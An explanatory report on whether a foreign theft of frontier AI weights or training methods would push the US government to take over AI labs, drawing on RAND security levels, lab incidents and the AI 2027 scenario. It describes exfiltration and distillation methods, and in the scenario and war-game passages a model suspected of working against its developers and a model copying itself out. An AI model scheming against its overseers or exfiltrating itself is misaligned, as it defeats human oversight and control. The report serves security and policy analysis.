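# Theft of frontier AI models by a foreign state as a trigger for government takeover

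## What can be stolen from an AI lab, how well it is guarded, and what a takeover would be

A few private companies, most of them American, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some forecasters expect a foreign state, most likely China, to steal one of these models or the secrets behind it, and expect the US government to respond by taking emergency control of the companies. It is uncertain whether a theft would trigger such a response, and the evidence comes mostly from older spying scandals and smaller losses at AI companies.

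As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model. But *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a nonprofit research institute with long ties to US national security work, counts at least one permanent leak of a then-leading model, and arguably two: one of Meta's language models in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody has tied either leak to a foreign government.

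### What a thief gets, and what it still lacks

A rival can copy an AI lab's model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. It can also learn the lab's algorithmic secrets, which are its unpublished methods for building and training models. Or, from outside the lab, it can put questions to a model as any customer does and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

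Weights come closest to a finished product. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, a huge collection of data and extensive engineering. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone with a copy of the weights can skip all of that. According to RAND, they need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout the weights fit into. In 2024, the chips cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The company's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers, so nobody watches or blocks what the thief asks the stolen copy to do.

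Running a stolen copy for a few engineers is cheap, but running it for millions of users, or as thousands of software agents around the clock, takes data centers full of chips, which the theft doesn't supply. The copy also becomes outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the original computing. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn to build its own models.

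Algorithmic secrets help a rival build its own models. They include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, and tricks for running models cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained toward the kind they prefer. An adversary that obtained this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterward much more useful. The RAND researchers therefore think some methods are worth more to a rival than any single model.

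A stolen method is worth little, though, unless the thief has chips, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who has them. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models did about as well as leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit better methods for at least part of that efficiency. But DeepSeek still needed a large stock of chips. The $5.6 million it reported for training covered only the final run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware well above $500 million.

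Theft of secrets of this kind is also hard to prove. They are kept in code, slides, chat messages and people's memories. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the most important ideas in the field are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, which makes the OpenAI bugging case of autumn 2026 relevant here. When a copy of a company's weights turns up on a foreign server, it is clear that they were stolen, even if the thief is unknown. But when a foreign lab starts using a method that an American lab kept to itself, it may have stolen the method, hired someone who knew it, or thought of it independently. Investigators may never get as far as attribution, which means establishing who carried out a theft and with what confidence, because they cannot show that a theft took place.

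The two kinds of loss overlap a little, because someone who has a model's weights can learn from them some of the methods used to train it. Someone who steals only the methods does not get a trained model.

Distillation means collecting a stronger model's answers and training a weaker model to imitate them, which requires no break-in. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accuses three Chinese labs of doing this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. The distiller never holds the original weights. It needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it, and the trained model picks up only the abilities that show in the answers.

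Anthropic considers a distillation attempt successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts and a model trained on them gets clearly better at coding, hacking or biology tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's latest risk report. The company's main defense is to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. In one recent model, Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the remarks that the main model makes between the steps of a task. Anthropic tested this defense by training other models on the resulting transcripts. They gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic concedes that the defense is "not yet highly robust" against someone determined to get around it.

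Anthropic expects that stricter customer checks and better defenses against distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive to rivals.

### Why labs limit outgoing traffic

The size of the weights helps protect them. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each parameter occupies one byte. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, copying takes about 18.5 days, and at 100 kilobits per second, about five years.

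This arithmetic is the reason for egress limits, which cap how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic announced what it called preliminary egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its security systems detect unusual outgoing traffic and can then cut the connection. Anthropic said it hoped eventually to set the caps so low that even an intruder who controlled much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. It also said that setting the caps had a side benefit, because it first had to find out what data normally left its systems.

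A cap slows a thief down, but how much that helps depends on how quickly the defenders notice. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient intruders, including state hackers) go undiscovered for years, so 18.5 days is not long. A much lower cap would help more, but the machines that hold the weights also have to answer customers. If a popular service sends out a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, its ordinary answers alone take 32 megabits per second, about three times the 10-megabit cap in the example.

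The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful tool that need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. RAND partly sided with the first group. For labs that face state attackers, it recommends limits enforced by hardware and simple, restricted interfaces, so that staff can use the weights without being able to copy them.

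None of this protects algorithmic secrets. A training system of 50,000 lines of code is perhaps 2 megabytes, a millionth the size of the weights in the example. It would pass through the 10-megabit connection in under two seconds.

### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss AI lab security mostly use the scale that RAND published in 2024, which runs from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5). RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes by money, skill and staff, from lone amateurs to the best-equipped states. It then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, with help from about 30 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically use the method it guards against. Each level also includes all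 the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor sign-in, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
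| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can use the weights and how; a program against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; staff experienced with intelligence agencies; four independent layers |
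| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is the important one for theft by a foreign government. Eight of the 38 methods are realistic only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that has prepared for criminals may not have considered them. States also stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND's recommendations for SL4 therefore avoid relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and RAND warns that this level sacrifices much more convenience and productivity than the lower ones.

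SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 the operations to which they devote their full resources, which they reserve for a handful of targets. A government that regarded a frontier model as decisive for its military or economy would presumably include it in that handful, and then SL4 would not be enough. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that a company trying to do so would probably need help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since made a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach it.

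The upper half of the scale is less well supported than the lower. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details at SL3. Their views on the levels above that ranged more widely. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that was trying its hardest. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Much of the relevant experience is secret. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the great majority of the state operations they know about. If they are right, estimates based on public cases understate states' capabilities.

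Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since developed a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic secrets. They list 44 ways of obtaining such secrets, and their experts rated those that rely on people, such as loose talk and cooperative insiders, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Their central remedy is compartmentalization, which limits each employee's knowledge to the part of the work their job requires. The top two levels call for isolated buildings, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. AI research has traditionally relied on open discussion, and a lab run this way would resemble a weapons laboratory more than a software company. Labs may be unable to implement some of these measures without government help, the researchers add.

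### Where the labs stood in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since examined both labs' security, said neither fully met SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and the government should require them to. Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

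Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise score. Outsiders mostly cannot see what separates SL3 from SL2: how many people can use the weights, through what software, and whether anyone reads the alarms. An outside reviewer has to infer these things from interviews and public documents, and could be off by a level in either direction. Accounts of the report also do not fully agree on the score, since Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies clearly below SL3.

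The objection is much weaker against the main finding, because Anthropic had already conceded it. An appendix to the company's risk report of August 14, 2026 covers the security of its model weights. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and so are state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers. The company calls its protections ASL-3, after its own scale of AI Safety Levels, which is separate from RAND's similarly named scale. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a lab that leaves out the sophisticated ones could well be rated "just below" it.

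The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, and a requirement that staff with special privileges on the cloud systems sign in again every hour. The public version redacts caveats on six of them and does not identify which six. Anthropic expects security to get harder because it keeps adding data centers from suppliers whose security varies, and because its models, which attackers can use too, are improving faster than its defenses.

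*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, likewise puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. None of these sources is an independent inspection with full access, and the public evidence is thinner for OpenAI than for Anthropic. But the disagreement is about whether the labs fully meet a standard that was not designed to stop states, so the claim that a determined state could probably steal a frontier model's weights does not depend on the Financial Times's unnamed sources.

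In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology. This was a theft of algorithmic secrets, or fragments of them, and did not include the weights. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. According to the newspaper, the executives kept quiet because the hacker took no customer data, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right. But the company investigated the theft itself and relied on its own conclusion in deciding not to tell the government, which cannot respond to a theft it doesn't know about.

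In Anthropic's best-documented incident, people gained use of a model but no weights were lost. In April 2026, workers at outside firms that label training data for the company exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, according to ai.rud.is. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities. The workers could access it for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Its defenses against outsiders made little difference because the workers had a legitimate reason to be on the platform.

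In September 2026 Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in was part of a program for finding bugs (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Such programs exist so that friendly hackers find the holes first, and RAND's benchmark calls for them from SL2 upward. The team's small size is worrying because RAND's scale assumes that capable attacks take money and people. If three people with a good model can do what once took a large group, a lab's rating on that scale can fall even if its defenses stay the same. Anthropic (2026) draws a similar lesson from misuse of its own models between December 2025 and August 2026, in which AI allowed attackers to work faster and against more targets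 with fewer resources.

Labs have meanwhile sought people with intelligence experience. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June and took a seat on its safety and security committee. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a similar requirement, a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies before, because states have abilities that other attackers lack, but one director falls far short of a security team. Such appointments also mean that a lab's leaders and the agencies that would handle a theft already know each other, which could make their first contact after a theft easier.

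### A ladder of government control

From here on, "takeover" means that the government gains the final say over a lab's research, which staff have access to what, or its releases, whether or not it owns the company. Governments can also intervene in ways that fall well short of this. The possible interventions can be ordered by how much control they give the government.

The lowest level of government control is a duty to report. The company still makes all the decisions but must tell the government or the public about some of them. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would require developers to test their models for four categories of severe risk, publish summaries of the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months, though the company added that transparency alone would not be enough. A duty to report break-ins also belongs at this level. If one had covered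 the 2023 OpenAI breach, the company would have told the FBI within weeks.

Security mandates come next. The government sets a standard of protection and punishes companies that miss it. Neuberger's call for compulsory improvements is a call for such a mandate. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry meet RAND's SL4, which is in effect a call for a mandate too. Export controls also belong in this category. They are legal restrictions on passing technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, including those who live and work in the United States. A mandate usually leaves the company in charge of its research and products. But if the standard requires background checks and a government office decides who passes, the government has the final say over staff access, and by the definition above a takeover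 has begun.

On the third rung, the government can veto or delay a release. This is a limited form of takeover because the government has the final say over one of the company's central decisions, even though the company continues to hire, do research and earn money. A veto hinders distillation, since outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, but it does not protect the weights from theft. They are on the company's servers whether or not the model is released, and a thief may want an unreleased model most of all.

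The fourth rung is government staff on site, and its place on the ladder is the least certain. Officials who can only observe take less control from a company than a veto does, but officials who decide who enters, approve each use of the weights or sign off on experiments take far more. If RAND is right that a lab cannot reach SL5 without the national security agencies, a government that insists on SL5 has to send people. The terms would determine whether they help the lab or supervise it, and in an emergency the companies would have little time to negotiate those terms.

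Nationalization, the strongest form of takeover, transfers ownership of the company or its assets, such as the weights and the data centers, to the state. It is also the easiest form to recognize, because it takes a law, a seizure or a purchase. The state may still not control daily operations, since a government can own a facility and pay a private firm to run it.

A lab could instead stay privately owned while contracts, clearance rules and release approvals accumulate until officials have the final say on most important decisions. Writers on the subject call this soft nationalization. It has no clear starting date, so even when it follows a theft, it is hard to say how much of it the theft caused.

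## The forecast that a theft would bring the government in

Two texts popularized the idea of a theft followed by a government takeover. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, and that the discovery of Chinese spying at the labs would probably help trigger it. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a fictional month-by-month story in which China steals the leading American model.

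Both texts treat a theft as likely but differ on its consequences. Aschenbrenner expects it to help end private control of the technology. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to the theft with tighter security and cyberattacks on China. It gets a formal role in running the lab only eight months later, after an unrelated leak.

### Why Aschenbrenner expects a government project

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on how powerful he thinks AI will become. In 2024 he saw a real possibility that within three or four years companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would soon follow, and a country that had it a few months before its rivals might gain a decisive military advantage. If he is right, the labs hold the country's most important military secrets and guard them about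 as well as an ordinary startup.

*Lock Down the Labs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's chapter on security, sets different deadlines for protecting the weights and the algorithmic secrets. He didn't think the loss of GPT-4's weights would matter much, because China still wouldn't know how to build such models. He most fears a later theft, once a model can do AI research by itself. Even a country that was far behind could then run many copies of the stolen model and have them build its successors.

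He thought the secrets needed protection at once because the labs were already working out the methods that AGI would rely on. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, two years of progress help as much as a data center ten times larger, and four years as much as one a hundred times larger. He guessed that American limits on chip exports had raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a single year of leaked methods would cancel out the increase.

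He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. It is hard to say whether he was right, because thefts of methods are difficult to prove.

Aschenbrenner argues that a company can't solve the problem by spending more on security. Intelligence agencies have broken into iPhones knowing only the phone number, and into a nuclear weapons program whose computers had no outside connection. A security expert told him that even after a crash program by a private lab, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. The government can investigate employees before they get access, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers, and it has the National Security Agency's experience with foreign spies.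 Competition also discourages labs from improving security, because a lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown to do so falls behind its American rivals, even though the country would gain if every lab accepted it.

Aschenbrenner points out that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks AI labs could do the same, because only a few dozen people need to know the details of any one method. So private companies could probably hold off ordinary industrial espionage. His case for government custody applies only once China treats the labs as its most important target, and in 2024 he thought it probably wasn't doing so yet.

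Aschenbrenner's main historical example is also better evidence for secrecy than for government control. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite looked suitable for slowing neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against. The German project therefore turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. But Szilard and Fermi kept the result secret by choice, about a year before the full-scale American bomb project began.

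In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". He also wants the government involved so that no chief executive commands a superintelligence alone, so that someone can slow down when safety is in doubt, and so that America can manage its rivals. He considers it fairly likely that Chinese infiltration will be a major factor in the final trigger for a takeover, because once the infiltration becomes clear, every member of Congress and every security official will have a strong opinion about it.

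Even so, a discovered theft is only one part of the buildup he describes. AI first brings in enormous revenue and automates much of programming. Frightening demonstrations follow, perhaps of a model that helps novices make biological weapons or breaks into critical systems by itself. By 2026 or 2027 officials are scared and asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI, whether or not anyone has found a spy. His two precedents for a sudden mobilization, neither of which began with a theft, are the spring of 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks of Covid's arrival, and the Manhattan Project itself, which took off in December 1941 after two years of official neglect.

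He predicts what this report calls a takeover, though probably without nationalization. The government might work with the labs as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, labs and the government might form a joint venture. Labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He allows that the researchers could end up working for the military.

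### How the theft unfolds in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American labs, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In mid-2026, before China has stolen a model, its leader commits fully to AI and begins nationalizing Chinese AI research because the country is losing the race.

Chinese agencies already collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets all the time. Taking the weights is harder, and the agencies expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that might be out of reach by then.

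In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario "AI 2027", China waits before stealing a model from OpenBrain, a fictional US AI company. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company finds better methods, and it doesn't release the model. Officially, about 200 employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, but several of them are spies. China has coerced many of these spies, for instance through family who live there.

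In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Officials care most about its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and someone in the cabinet suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. Others call this premature. The president's advisers from the tech industry warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and before the theft he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department.

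China then takes the weights in under two hours. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials, willingly given or not, to get into about 25 servers. They extract encryption keys through a flaw in the hardware, and each server sends out about 4 percent of the model. Each piece is roughly 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to send at just under a gigabyte per second. The data center's connections carry about 100 gigabytes per second in total, so the extra traffic doesn't stand out much. A strict limit on outgoing data would have stopped this plan, because the 3-terabyte file would have taken about four weeks to send at 10 megabits per second.

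A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. A state is clearly behind the theft, and the government doesn't have to debate which one.

The White House puts OpenBrain "on a shorter leash" and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. The expanded team shuts most of the data centers' outside connections but has to keep the fast links between sites that train models together. The president also orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little serious damage, because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing to one heavily protected site without outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, but nobody reopens the question of nationalization.

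The government tightens control over the following months. In May the Defense Department contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their positions. So do people who sympathize with concerns about AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. One spy remains and keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the spy. It also prepares a plan to take the data centers of weaker American labs and give them to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense.

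The larger change comes in October. By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, and its safety researchers suspect that the model is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the public is furious. The government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, through which officials and executives jointly run the company's AI work. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't list the February theft among the government's reasons for creating the committee. The government worries that the AI has the wrong goals, that one private company is becoming too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs.

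The story then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-best American companies and sell most of their computing to OpenBrain. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The five companies' leaders agree in return for a share of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this soft nationalization, though it is faster and more visible than the gradual process the term usually describes.

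So the theft leads directly to closer supervision. The clearance rule in May goes further because the government decides who may work on the models, which meets one part of the definition of a takeover. But by May the president has also seen an early version of Agent-3, an even stronger model, so it is impossible to say how much of the rule is due to the theft.

The theft does have an indirect effect, because it shrinks OpenBrain's lead. DeepCent was about six months behind before it stole Agent-2 and is about two months behind in September. The November measures are meant to protect this lead, which has shrunk further because OpenBrain spent October training a safer, less capable model. If China had stolen nothing, the president would have had less reason to merge the companies.

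Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario as a story, also treats the theft as separate from the government's growing interest in AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his blog summary, the government starts drawing AI companies closer in early 2027, possibly because it has seen what AI could do in cyberwarfare. China recognizes AI's importance at about the same time and steals the weights. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he again expects AI hacking to push the government to step in. He thinks the companies will end up as sensitive suppliers, like uranium miners, but won't be fully nationalized.

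### The reasoning behind the fictional theft

Romeo Dean, another member of the team, explained the assumptions in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025). He added a numerical threshold to RAND's five security levels, so that a lab reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of withstanding the matching class of attacker for up to two months. He then asked how fast the leading American lab could reach higher levels.

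Dean put labs like OpenAI and Anthropic at the second level in late 2024, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading company could use the weights in their daily work. He expected labs to reach the third level in 2026, when models would become useful enough for AI research to make protection worth the inconvenience. This roughly matches the security reviews described earlier, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. The third level isn't meant to stop a state, so in his forecast China breaches the lab's security in early 2027. The lab then moves to the fourth level. He expects reaching the fifth to take about 12 months from the third, even with a top-priority government effort.

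Dean also estimated what share of insiders work for the other side. He began with 0.5 percent, which he considers roughly the proportion of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raised it to 1 percent for 2026. If about 2,000 employees know a lab's recent secrets, that comes to 20 people. He expects the lab to cut those 2,000 to about 200 after the theft and to around 100 by the end of 2027, partly because AI does more of the research. The estimate relies heavily on one historical project, and people who work at AI companies are easier to hire away than wartime scientists were, which gives China an alternative to recruiting spies.

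Dean asked people at AI security workshops about some of these points, and they largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030 and that reaching the fifth level would probably require government help. Attendees may be more worried than other security experts, though they also know more about the labs.

He expects officials to learn of the theft within a month. He thinks it will "partially" motivate them to step in and help the leading company improve its security, as will the growing appeal of AI's abilities. He does not forecast that they will take the company from its owners.

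The *AI 2027* team has since changed its expected dates. According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, though its members' median estimates were somewhat later. The date of the theft would presumably change too, because China in the scenario waits for a model worth using its one chance to steal.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from early 2026 on the team's blog, changes another assumption by giving OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. This makes a theft easier, since China can pick the worst protected of three nearly equal labs. It also makes a government takeover harder, because officials who wanted to protect the best American models would have to control three companies, and the two that had lost nothing could object to being punished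 for a competitor's failure.

### What war games can add

Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments and companies and decide how to respond to events. The games forced them to be specific about who would do what. But *AI 2027* has no tally of how many games included a theft or what the players representing the White House did about it, so the exercises can't serve as a separate test of the scenario they helped shape.

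RAND runs exercises about AGI in a different format. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants deal with a crisis that is also a sign of a larger change in AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the meeting, and participants discuss options their staffs have prepared, then make a recommendation to the president. This format would suit a theft well, because participants would have to choose between a security order, retaliation and a takeover based on the same facts.

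The most relevant published result comes from a RAND exercise about a different crisis, a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants in this Robot Insurgency scenario favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A theft of weights could also leave officials unsure whom to blame. Spies may have taken the weights, or the model may have copied itself out, a possibility that Dean's forecast also covers. Officials who blamed China would want to retaliate and speed up American research, while those who blamed the model would want to stop using it. In *AI 2027*, officials know immediately who is responsible, which removes what may be the hardest part of the decision.

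### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo and colleagues never set out the route from theft to takeover as a formal argument. Put together from both texts, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI is becoming decisive for military and economic power, and American officials come to believe this.
2. A foreign state steals a leading model's weights or the methods behind it.
3. The US government discovers the theft and establishes which state was responsible.
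4. Officials conclude that private companies cannot guard such models.
5. The government takes control of the labs.

Each step might not happen even if the earlier ones do. If each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a one in three chance. The total chance of a takeover could be much higher, because the government might take control for other reasons.

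Both texts argue at length that AI is important, Aschenbrenner's on the basis of military power and *AI 2027* on the basis of hacking and AI that speeds up AI research. Their forecasts of when officials will recognize this are less certain. In *AI 2027*, most of the government still underestimates AI in May 2027, three months after the theft, and only the president and his advisers are well informed.

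They also give detailed reasons to expect a theft. Aschenbrenner relies on what intelligence agencies have done before and how carelessly the labs behave. Dean adds numbers for staff, spies and security levels.

The claims that a theft would be discovered and attributed have much less support. Aschenbrenner calls the discovery of Chinese infiltration inevitable but doesn't explain how it will happen, and his evidence that theft is easy counts against discovery. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading the labs' research and code every night. If that was true, American officials either didn't know or couldn't prove it, and the labs stayed in private hands. Weak security makes theft more likely but also makes it less likely that anyone notices. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the thieves move so fast that they accept being seen, and by having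 an AI guard catch the theft. This is plausible for weights but much less so for algorithmic secrets, which Dean considers far harder to protect and whose theft the scenario describes as much harder to detect.

The conclusion that private companies have failed is mainly Aschenbrenner's. He makes a serious argument that only the government can vet staff, punish leakers and match foreign agencies. Dean's workshop participants support the weaker claim that companies need the government's help, which a company can accept while keeping control of its research. Officials might also remember that the government loses secrets. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from federal computers.

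Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of a government takeover on the precedents of the Manhattan Project and Covid, and on his conviction that no government would leave superintelligence to a startup. *AI 2027* offers little support for the idea that theft would trigger a takeover. In its scenario, the president learns that China has the best American model and still leaves OpenBrain's executives in charge.

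The forecasts could themselves affect the outcome. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essay isn't the neutral description he claims, and that by presenting AI as a matter of national survival it makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* includes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance says he read *AI 2027*. It also complains that readers mostly take the scenario as a warning about competition with China. An official who remembers it that way might see a real theft as the moment for a government takeover, even though the president in the scenario didn't.

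### Four triggers without a theft

By June 2026 the US government had begun to intervene in the release of AI models, so analysts could reason from events as well as scenarios. That month, the Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* listed four developments that could push Washington toward much stronger control.

The essay's first trigger is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking, biology or independent research, especially if the lab admits that releasing it would be unsafe. Another is that officials learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves. The essay also lists military dependence, because armed forces that rely on a model for cyber operations or targeting will demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company's rules. The remaining trigger is a geopolitical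 shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems in a threatening way.

Theft of a model isn't on the list, but the essay later raises it as a possible subject for talks between the United States and China. The essay also says that secret evidence of Chinese access to the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model may have contributed to one government restriction that month, but that this is unlikely to have been the main reason.

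The difference comes from what each writer thinks the government wants. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, officials want to keep the model away from China. In the Cairo Review essay, they want to know what the labs are building, use it themselves, and have a say in who else gets it. A company with perfect security could still set off a confrontation by refusing the Pentagon. A company that lost its weights but cooperated fully might keep its management and face more security rules.

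The essay also predicts that the government would move in stages. It would first demand information, security measures and tests, then require its approval for some training runs and releases. The third stage would be classified development, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. Nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures fell short or there was a crisis, because it would raise difficult questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law. The most likely outcome in the essay is therefore similar to the one Aschenbrenner compares to Boeing, but it would come about more slowly and wouldn't depend on espionage.

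A theft could still matter through the last trigger. If China used a stolen American model in its military, Washington would see the kind of threat the essay describes. But a model that Chinese engineers built themselves would look just as threatening, and officials might never learn whether the model was stolen.

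## Soviet atomic spying and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The usual precedent for a government takeover prompted by spying is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In February of that year, newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. By August the Act was law, giving the US government a monopoly on most nuclear technology and making nearly all information about it secret.

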